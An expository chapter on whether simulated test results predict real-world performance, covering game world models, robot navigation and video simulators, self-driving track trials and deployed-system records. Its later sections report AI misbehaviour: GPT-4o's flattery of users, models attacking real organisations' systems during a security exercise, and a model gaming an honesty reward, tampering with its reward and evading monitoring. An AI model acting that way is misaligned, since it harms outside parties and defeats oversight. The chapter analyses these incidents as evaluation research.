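Later researchers trained neural networks to imitate a world from recordings of it. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scene from the computer game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played by an agent that moved at random, and trained a network to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. They then trained a small agent entirely inside this learned copy.

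In early attempts, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the copy's monsters from firing at all in some games and made fireballs vanish as they formed in others. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest two reasons. The copy had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random players seldom reached. The agent could also read the copy's internal memory, whereas the real game hides its internal state from players.

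They made the copy harder to exploit by raising its temperature, which made its predictions more random. The table gives average scores for agents trained at five temperatures, with the spread across games.

| Temperature | Score in the copy | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
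| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

An agent that acts at random survives about 210 steps in the real game. The agents trained at the two lowest temperatures did no better, although they scored nearly perfectly in the copy. A developer who chose the temperature by the score in the copy would have chosen the worst agent.

At a temperature of 0.10, however, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent could not learn to dodge. Every agent would have scored close to 2,100, so the result isn't really an exploit. This is one of the two exceptions to the theorem on model exploitation.

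At a temperature of 1.15, the copy was harder than the game, and the agent did better in the game than in training. At 1.30, the copy was so hard that the agent learned less. The best setting, 1.15, could not be identified from scores in the copy alone. Ha and Schmidhuber found it by testing the agent in 100 real games at each temperature, which was easy because the real game was also software.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode and points out that an agent trained in a learned world optimises against the quirks of a neural network. These quirks are harder to fix than a missing delay in a service twin.

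### Robots that slid along walls

Hand-built simulators have exploitable flaws as well. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) examined Habitat, a simulator used for a navigation competition that year. They set up cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room, scanned it to make a simulated replica, and tested nine navigation agents in both. The agents had trained in other simulated buildings and had never seen this room. Each agent made 45 journeys in the replica and 45 on a real wheeled robot. The real journeys took about 40 hours in total.

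The Habitat simulator let a robot slide along any obstacle it hit, as many simulators do to make movement smoother for human players. The real robot stopped on contact. Habitat also measured a slide as the straight-line distance between its start and end, even if that line ran through a wall. Agents had learned to use this to cut corners, and their paths could appear shorter than the shortest possible one.

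The main score was 0 for a failed journey and, for a successful one, the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. The table gives average scores for five of the nine agents and the average over all nine. The agents received colour images, depth-camera images, or depth estimates computed from colour images.

| Agent | Real robot | Simulation with sliding | Simulation without sliding |
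|---|---|---|---|
| A: depth camera | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| B: colour camera | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| C: estimated depth | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| D: estimated depth | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| E: colour camera | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Average of all nine | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

To measure how well simulation predicted reality, Kadian and colleagues used the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, calculated with one pair of scores for each agent. If agent i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all agents, then

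SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) ÷ √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² )

The sums run over the agents. An agent's term in the numerator is positive if it scores above average in both worlds or below average in both, and negative if it scores above average in only one. The result lies between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means that a plot of the real scores against the simulated ones is close to a rising straight line.

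With the competition's settings, the coefficient was 0.603 for the efficiency score and only 0.18 for the plain success rate. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, so their simulated success rates barely differed, although their real ones varied widely. Kadian and colleagues then tried every combination of sliding on or off with eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. Turning off both sliding and noise gave the best match. It raised the coefficient to 0.875 for efficiency and 0.844 for success, and cut the number of wrongly ordered pairs of agents from 9 of 36 to 5.

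These improvements are probably somewhat overstated. The team chose the best of 22 settings by its fit to nine agents, then reported the fit for the same nine. Testing the chosen settings on new agents would have given a fairer estimate. Even without that selection, the correlations would be imprecise because there were only nine agents. The usual 95% interval is about 0.41 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.844, and about −0.55 to 0.75 for 0.18.

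The study is also better evidence that sliding distorted the test than that it produced bad agents. On the real robot, the three agents trained with sliding averaged 0.61, while the six trained without it averaged 0.55. The two groups also trained with different amounts of noise, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sliding. In larger simulated homes, where the team did not use a real robot, the agents trained with sliding lost more on average when it was switched off.

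The best noise setting for testing may not be the best for training. Testing without noise gave the highest correlation between simulated and real results, perhaps because the noise model, which came from another project, did not suit the robot's real conditions. But for each kind of input, the agent trained with full noise did better on the real robot than the one trained with half as much.

Later robotics work used the coefficient too. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found that simulated results predicted real ones better when the simulated and real tests followed the same procedure. For example, the researchers stopped picking the best version from each simulated training run and used the last one, as they had to with real robots.

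### The right order with the wrong scores

Simulated scores can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. Suppose three agents succeed 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in reality but 30%, 35% and 40% of the time in simulation. Every simulated score is half the real one, yet the correlation is exactly 1 because the three points lie on a straight line.

The correlation may also be a poor guide to the order. As *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains, it can be unstable when agents have similar real success rates, and it does not check directly whether the simulation ranks them correctly. Robotics researchers therefore often report a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

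MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| × [1 if the simulation reverses i and j, otherwise 0]

For each agent, the measure takes the largest difference between its real score and that of any agent the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over the n agents. A value of zero means that the simulation reverses no pair.

In the table, for example, agent D is ahead of agent E by 0.20 on the real robot but behind it in the simulation with sliding, so each agent contributes 0.20 to the sum. Without sliding, the simulation correctly ranks D ahead. Over all nine agents, the published averages give an MMRV of about 0.11 with sliding and 0.04 without it. The remaining ranking mistakes are mostly between agents of similar quality, so they matter less to somebody choosing among them.

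MMRV can miss errors too. It will be close to zero if all the agents are about equally good in reality, even if the simulation ranks them at random. It also doesn't measure errors in the level of the scores, so a developer also needs the average difference between simulated and real scores.

*PrimeSim* (2026) shows why the level of a simulator's scores can matter, especially for the best agents. It compares two learned video simulators on eight robot policies. One simulator's scores correlated at 0.91 with the reference scores, but it underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. A developer waiting for a policy to pass 80% could have kept training one that already had. The reference was another simulator rather than a physical robot, so the result doesn't directly measure the reality gap.

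### Learned video simulators and real robots

Ha and Schmidhuber's copy of the game could not keep track of the number of monsters, but current video models can generate realistic views from a robot's cameras. Given a starting image and the robot's intended movements, the model generates the images that should follow. The policy uses these images to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats.

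*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared simulated results with more than 1,600 physical trials. The first part tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with instructions such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. People judged whether each attempt succeeded. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but success rates were lower in simulation than in the physical trials.

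The team then edited the starting images to include unfamiliar objects, toys or backgrounds, and rebuilt the scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object to handle would hurt performance the most and that extra toys on the table would hurt it the least. The videos suggested why new objects caused problems. When told to pick up an unfamiliar brush, for example, the robot reached for a familiar banana.

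Other video simulators have the opposite bias. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies on three tasks, and both of its simulators made the tasks easier than in reality. It used only five real attempts per policy and task, so the size of the error is uncertain. Because learned simulators can make tasks either too hard or too easy, developers can't apply one standard correction to all of them.

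*RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between its simulated results for eight policies and their standing in RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, with an MMRV of 0.002. But the second simulator received the sequence of actions that each policy had already produced in a real trial, and only had to predict the outcome. The policy never saw the generated images, so it could not react to mistakes in them or exploit them. The policies in *RoboWorld* did respond to the simulated world, so its result is more relevant to an agent being improved in one.

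Running a simulator with less computation can make its policy rankings stop matching those from real robots. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three policies inside five video simulators and reduced the number of steps used to generate each image to two. In the simulators trained only to reconstruct images, a policy called Octo then ranked above one called OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots. The real order held in two simulators whose training also accounted for how scenes change over time. A team that validates a slow version of a simulator and then runs a faster one needs to repeat the validation.

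Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, found that the openly available video models they tried were unreliable when a robot touched or moved objects. They kept a conventional physics simulator and used short videos of real rooms to make its scenes look right. Results in the simulator had an average correlation of 0.9 with those in real trials. Briefly training each policy on simulated images before the test could improve the match, but the tested policy would then differ slightly from the one that will run on the robot.

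The main limitation of these results is the choice of policies. The Gemini policies learned from people operating real robots, and the team used the video simulator only to test them. An accurate ranking of such policies does not show that the simulator would stay accurate if developers trained thousands of versions to raise their scores in it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, also warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw, both of which Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did.

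### Driving scenarios replayed on a test track

A simulation can also help a developer find failures worth checking in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian started across the road, hesitated and walked on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping and how long the stop lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in about 2% of 1,294 simulated runs.

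The test-track trial covered seven cases, using a real car and a dummy pedestrian on a moving platform. Two cases had been unsafe in simulation. Three had been safe but close to unsafe ones, meaning that slightly different timing led to a failure. The other two had only safe cases around them.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Runs with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
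| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 9 |
| Safe, with safe cases around it | 5 | 5 |

The unsafe verdict held in 62.5% of runs and the safe verdict in 93.3%. In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. This is a very good result for finding dangerous situations, since a random choice from the simulated cases would mostly have given uneventful drives. Track time is also scarce. About eight people needed half a day to prepare and another half-day for some 25 runs.

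The 93.3% rate makes a safe result in simulation look more reassuring than it is. If the track rates applied to all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the 26 that were unsafe in simulation would be unsafe in reality, but so would about 85 of the 1,268 that were safe in simulation. The true number is probably well below 85, because Fremont and colleagues deliberately picked borderline cases for the track. But five runs are too few to establish that the clearly safe cases are safe in reality. Even if the car failed in 45% of such runs, it would pass all five about one time in twenty.

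Only one of the safe cases went wrong. Its simulated distance was 5.85 metres, but on the track the car came within 1.94 metres. The nearby failures were a warning, but the distance alone was not, because it was larger than that of one of the clearly safe cases.

Several things could explain the mismatches. A person started the dummy by hand after a countdown, so its timing was not exactly as planned. Fremont and colleagues fed the actual timings of several runs back into the simulator, but the car's path still differed from the real one. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight slope. Five repetitions of the same simulation also differed from one another, because the driving software or its connection to the simulator varied. Some disagreements between simulation and track may therefore reflect this variation rather than an error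 in the simulated road. Running each simulated case several times and reporting a failure rate, instead of a single verdict, would have helped to separate the variation from the error.

Recordings from the car helped explain the six unsafe runs. In the collision, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four other runs, it switched back and forth between giving way and driving on. In the sixth, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

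### Credibility rules for automated vehicles

Regulators now ask for evidence about the simulator as well as results from it. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

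Simulation is only one part of the required evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, summarises a companion regulation that calls for virtual, track and real-world tests, followed by monitoring of vehicles in use. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the credibility requirement also covered track and real-world tests at the draft stage. That is sensible because a track test also simplifies the road, for example by using a dummy that somebody starts by hand in place of a pedestrian.

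The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they are the start of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. A credibility assessment covers a simulator only at a particular time and for particular uses. If a manufacturer then spends a year improving its driving software against that simulator, the software may reach situations in which assessors never compared the simulator with reality.

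### Without fixed physics

The paired trial carries over directly to software. A developer can run several agents on a service twin and on a live test account, then calculate the correlation, the MMRV and the average difference in scores. For services, this should often take much less time than the 40 hours with a robot. The developer can also easily copy the sliding experiment by adding a realistic delay to the twin, removing it, and checking which version ranks the agents in the same order as the live service.

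Fremont and colleagues' method of feeding real timings back into the simulator would help here too. If the access-removal tool fails on the live identity service, the developer can set the twin's delay to the one recorded in that run and test the tool again. If the tool then fails on the twin, the delay explains the failure. If it still succeeds, something else in the twin is inaccurate.

Other lessons depend on small changes in the physical world usually having small effects. If a pedestrian steps out slightly later, the car's drive usually changes only slightly, so safe results in similar cases are some evidence that a case is safe. Software's behaviour can change abruptly. If a live service returns accounts in pages of 100, a tool that reads only the first page works perfectly for a company with 100 employees but misses someone at a company with 101. Success in a group of similar scenarios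 is therefore weaker evidence about the next one, unless the developer knows where such limits lie.

A robot's surroundings also stay much the same when its program changes. The friction of a floor does not depend on which agent drives across it, so a comparison between simulation and reality will probably still be useful a year later. For an assistant, a correlation measured a year ago may no longer hold, because companies change their services without warning and people change their habits once they trust the assistant.

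Noise is harder to match in conversation than in robotics. Jakobi and colleagues could measure how much a sensor reading varied, and a developer can measure a service's delays in the same way, but human unpredictability has no single level to copy. Making the simulated customer's wording more random did help one customer-service agent, as described earlier, but it doesn't simulate a customer forgetting an order number or giving up in annoyance. Developers can replay recorded conversations instead of inventing such behaviour, but once a new agent says something the old one did not, the recorded replies no longer fit.

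Conversation also lacks an agreed measure of real-world success. A developer can check with a tape measure whether the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal. But in the tau-bench trials, customers' judgements of whether the agent had succeeded often differed from the result of the database check, so the same simulator could predict one well and the other badly. The developer has to decide which real outcome matters before using a correlation with it to judge the simulator.

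## Records of deployed systems

A company with many customers can compare a new system with its old one in an A/B test. It gives the new system to some customers and the old one to others, chosen at random, and measures a real outcome, such as how often each group books a room or buys a product. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in the outcome comes from the system or from chance. For language-model agents, much of the public record consists instead of companies' own accounts of launches, trials and accidents. These accounts describe in detail what went wrong, but they rarely show what would have happened otherwise.

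### Bookings and purchases

*150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2019) describes about 150 models that the travel site Booking.com had put in front of its customers. The researchers compared the models' gains on offline tests, which use stored records, with business results in live trials. A summary of the paper lists as one lesson that model performance is not the same as business performance. The projects brought the company strong business value, but a better offline score did not establish that customers would book more.

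A model's offline score can rise while bookings stay the same. In a hypothetical case, a new model predicts more accurately which hotel a visitor will book, but most of its extra correct predictions are for visitors who would have found that hotel anyway.

In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) trained a system on simulated shoppers and then tried it on real ones. Learning by trial and error on customers of Taobao, one of the largest online shopping sites, would have taken a long time and lost sales. The team first ran a search engine with random settings for some real visitors and collected about 400 million records. They used these records to build simulated shoppers, who arrive with a search request, see a page of products, and buy, turn the page or leave. The search engine received a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise.

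Shi and colleagues found that a powerful learning algorithm could easily do well with the simulated shoppers and poorly with real ones. The simulation was most accurate when the new engine behaved like the one in the records, but an engine that hardly differs from the old one can hardly improve on it. Their compromise was to reduce the reward for unusual settings. An action a is a list of numbers that controls how the engine ranks products, and ‖a‖ is its overall size. If r is the original reward, the new one is

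r′ = r ÷ (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

The team set ρ to 1 and μ to 0.01, because most actions in the records were small. A sale earns its full reward if the action's size is 0.01 or less, but only two thirds of it if the size is 0.51. The larger action is therefore worth taking only if it raises expected sales by 50%.

In a live experiment on Taobao, the engine trained with this restriction always sold more to real customers than the engine trained without it, by value and by number of items. The restriction limited how far the engine could exploit its simulation. Shi and colleagues do not report the engines' simulated scores, so we can't tell how much of the unrestricted engine's apparent advantage in simulation was false.

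They also compared the restricted engine with two simpler ones fitted directly to the records. A purchase followed 10.1% of the pages shown by the restricted engine, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the others, and revenue was more than 2% higher. The team reports no live comparison with Taobao's usual search engine, so the result shows that a simulation can produce a useful system, but not that this one was better than what customers already had.

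The simulated shoppers also went out of date. The team tested two engines in new simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. One engine had trained with shoppers that copied recorded choices, and after a month it did worse than random settings. The other had trained with shoppers learned jointly with the search engine, so that they could respond to engines unlike the recorded one. Its advantage shrank more slowly. These tests took place in simulators, so they only suggest how quickly a policy would have lost its value on the real site.

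### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A user's approval of a chatbot's reply is further from what the user needs than a purchase is from what a shop wants. OpenAI found this when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

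Before the launch, the company had the following evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| A launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

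The experts had not explicitly identified sycophancy in their hands-on testing. OpenAI had to choose between favourable metrics and the experts' vague unease, and it launched because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The people in the A/B test were real users with their own requests, which makes them more realistic than any simulator or paid participant. But OpenAI still had to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use in place of their considered judgment. A user who is told that a poor business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up and regret it six months later. A larger trial would have measured the immediate approval more precisely, but it would not have recorded the regret.

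OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. If the model can give a frank reply or a flattering one, the frank reply might score 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

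| Weight on the main reward | Weight on user ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

If the ratings have a weight of 20%, training still favours frank replies. If a second new signal that also favours agreeable replies gets another 20%, training starts to favour flattery, although neither signal would have caused this alone. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one by one. But its account makes it plausible that a model can overfit to live feedback much as it can to a simulated judge.

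OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the launch before it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The size of the audience may have helped it notice the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier statement about the withdrawal, puts the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week. A fault that seriously affects one user in 10,000 would affect 50,000 of them, but a trial with 10,000 users would include only one such case on average.

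The company first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, then restored the previous version of the model. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let poor behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good. The power to block a launch matters when, as in April, somebody has already noticed a problem. For some launches, the company planned an additional trial with volunteers, who can describe problems that a thumbs-up conceals.

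### A real shop after a simulated one

Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, developed Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business. It then worked with Anthropic to see how a model would manage a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first month. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, had a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, and Andon Labs staff restocked it.

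The shop lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, metal cubes became popular, and Claudius sold them at a loss. Claudius also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had invented.

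Anthropic's two reports are the company's own account of one shop, without a control group. They give no Vending-Bench scores for the models that ran the shop, so they can't show how well simulated profits predicted real ones. They are more useful as a record of behaviour that a simulated shop would have to include, such as customers negotiating for amusement or copying one another's odd requests.

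The real shop was also partly simulated. Claudius's email tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling the model. The customers were employees of an AI company who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave, which most shop customers would not do. The losses are therefore a poor estimate of what an ordinary shop would have lost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that with newer models, better tools and revised instructions, the business largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but also more realistic promises.

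Anthropic did not test these changes separately, and it reported that its staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. A simulator built from their conversations in the first phase would therefore have contained too many hagglers for the second. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later took over as customers, they found new ways to get free goods, so the improvement Anthropic saw with its own staff did not make the shop safe with a new group of determined customers.

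In the second phase, a narrow target also produced a misleading result. Anthropic added another agent as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. A developer who counted only discounts would have judged the change a success. Anthropic suggests that the business may have begun to make money despite the chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

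Anthropic concludes that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far". The shop supports this in a general way, because it produced situations nobody had planned. For instance, one employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to agree until somebody told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

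The comparisons so far assume that an agent behaves the same way in simulation and in deployment, but a language model can notice signs that it is in a test, such as an invented company name or nine new employees who introduce themselves in identical sentences. Even the real shop had such signs. Claudius discovered that it was communicating through Slack, although it had been told it was using email. If a model behaves differently when it thinks it is in a test, its score may not reflect how it behaves with real users.

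The size of this effect depends on two differences. Let p be the share of test runs in which the model takes its situation for a test, and q the share of real runs in which it makes the same judgement by mistake. Let a be its success rate when it thinks it is in a test, and b its success rate when it thinks the situation is real. If the two worlds are otherwise the same, then

test score = pa + (1 − p)b
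real success rate = qa + (1 − q)b
test score − real success rate = (p − q)(a − b)

Suppose the IT assistant checks that an account is really closed in 95% of the runs it classifies as tests and 70% of the runs it classifies as real. If it classifies 60% of tests and 20% of real requests as tests, its test score is 85% and its real success rate is 75%, a gap of 10 percentage points.

The gap disappears if the model can't distinguish tests from real use (p = q) or behaves the same way in both (a = b). A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the score is wrong. A developer can check by running the same scenario with and without the signs that reveal it as a test, and comparing what the model does.

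The effect can also go in either direction. A model may take more care because it expects to be graded, or less care because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In the second case, a model that mistakes real use for a test can do serious harm even if q is tiny and the average scores are almost equal.

### Real organisations taken for part of an exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes this opposite error. The company had been testing its models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on an invented network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006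 runs and found six in which models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. All four are single incidents reconstructed from transcripts. The table summarises what each model took its surroundings to be.

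| Model | How it interpreted the real system | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Part of the exercise | Continued |
| Opus 4.7 | At first part of the exercise; in all four runs it eventually recognised a real system | Continued |
| Mythos 5 | Possibly real, then simulated | Continued |
| An internal research model | Simulated for most of the run, then real and unrelated to the exercise | Stopped |

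Early on, Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if it was on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw showed the year as 2026. A model's training data ends before anyone uses the model, so the correct date can look invented. Fifteen real systems later ran harmful software that the model had published. When automatic scanners began to install the software, the model assumed they were scripted characters in the exercise.

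In two of the Opus 4.7 runs, the model made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but reasoned that it must be part of the exercise anyway. Opus 4.6 gave similar answers when Anthropic questioned it about its target. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, it said in 79% of its answers that somebody had built the system for the exercise, and in the other 21% that the system was real but still part of the exercise. It never answered that the system probably belonged to an unrelated third party, and it had considered that possibility in only 1% of its reasoning blocks during the run.

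So a developer who measures test recognition has to check both whether the model classifies the system as real and whether it classifies its actions on that system as permitted. A model that classifies the system as real can still do harm if it is wrong about permission. The 79% and 21% figures also come from the model's answers to questions asked after the run, which may not match what guided its actions during the run.

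The incidents don't provide a rate for this kind of error. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but Anthropic does not say how many of the other runs brought a model into contact with a real outside system. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from other kinds of test. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic scan selected and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. This suggests that such incidents were rare, but it is little evidence of how a model would behave if it encountered real systems more often.

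### A false belief or a convenient one

In July, Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The instructions had contained a false statement, and the models had, "arguably reasonably", taken real systems for simulated ones. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed more of the failure to the models. Its preliminary investigation found motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence so as to keep a belief that lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company still held that the test set-up had contributed.

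An accidental internet connection can't explain a separate incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running its own exercise with Mythos 5 and had deliberately given it internet access. When the model failed to reach its simulated target, it tried to attack a real software project. Anthropic says the attempt did not succeed.

The institute then examined how the model responded to better information. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports the findings, published in October. Mythos 5 continued even after repeated statements that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. It often acknowledged that it might cause harm, and in its reasoning it frequently treated real targets as simulated to justify continuing. This is strong evidence that the model did not merely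 lack the right facts.

Anthropic also replayed the run from a chosen point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13% under similar conditions. The replays are the closest thing in these accounts to a controlled experiment, because the situation stayed much the same while the model changed. They show that the set-up alone did not determine the outcome. But they cover only one scenario, and they start from a point that Mythos 5 reached through its own earlier choices, which another model might never have made.

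These findings limit what a more accurate description of the test can achieve. In the notation above, telling the model the truth should lower q, the rate at which it mistakes real situations for tests. But that helps only if the model behaves better when it believes a situation is real. If it attacks whether or not it believes this, a and b are equally bad, and the test score will match behaviour in real use, but both will be unacceptable.

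Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In requirements engineering terms, the old sentence was an assumption about the world (W), which turned out to be false. The new one is part of the specification (S), so it still applies if the test environment is connected to the internet by mistake. Evaluators must also state which targets are in scope, confirm that the exercise can be solved, and monitor runs so they can stop any that exceed their limits. The exercise needs to be solvable because agents often look for other routes when the intended target is unavailable. Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its own target and tried eight times to end the task before it attacked the outside system.

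METR is investigating the four incidents that Anthropic found. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the first agreement lasts eight weeks and gives METR broad access to transcripts and employees. An outside investigation is valuable because Anthropic has been describing the failures of its own models and tests.

### Habits learned in faulty training environments

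Anthropic's August account also says that in February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks had mentioned a reviewer, and the habit had spread to tasks that didn't. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding one disclaimer after another. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

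This is surrogate world optimisation in the agent itself, and the developer caught it before release. Comments addressed to an imaginary reviewer would have been useless to a user who asked for a short program. They were also easy to notice, whereas a model that had learned to announce success as soon as a service accepts a request would be harder to detect from its replies.

In April the company stopped all changes to its main collection of training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewards a model could cheat, broken tasks and configuration errors. It returned the flagged environments to use only after repairs. Even after this overhaul, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

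To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found exploitable. It then placed the model in simulated versions of the summer's security incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems. In further tests, it tampered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the security simulations.

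Comparing one model before and after training provides good evidence that the faulty environments caused the change. Anthropic suspects that similar faults, which it had not fully removed, contributed to the July incidents, but the experiment does not establish this. The 80 environments were a concentrated selection of bad ones, unlike the mixture used to train the company's released models. In the tests, another language model supplied the result of every action, so the experiment measured how far bad behaviour carried over from one set of simulations to another.

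## Testing whether scenario coverage carries over to real use

Other companies' records can warn a developer about what might go wrong, but they can't show how well a satisfaction score for one particular tool will hold for its own users. For that, the developer has to compare simulated results with real ones, in seven steps:

1. State the claim and the users it concerns.
2. Draw a random sample of real use.
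3. Turn the sample into scenarios, and weight them by how common each kind of request is and how much harm a failure would do.
4. Send the same requests to the twin and to the live service.
5. Run a random sample of the scenarios in both worlds.
6. Release the tool in stages.
7. Repeat the test when the users, the services or the models change.

Suppose the developer of the access-removal tool from the earlier example now sells it to several hundred companies, has rewritten it, and wants to know whether the new version is ready to replace the old one. The numbers in this example are invented.

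### A claim that could turn out to be false

Before seeing any results, the developer should write down a claim that is specific enough to test, unlike "the tool works". It should include the users, the outcome, the period and the pass mark. For example, the claim could be that, over the next three months, at least 90% of removal requests from current customers will leave the former employee with no access by the time the message appears.

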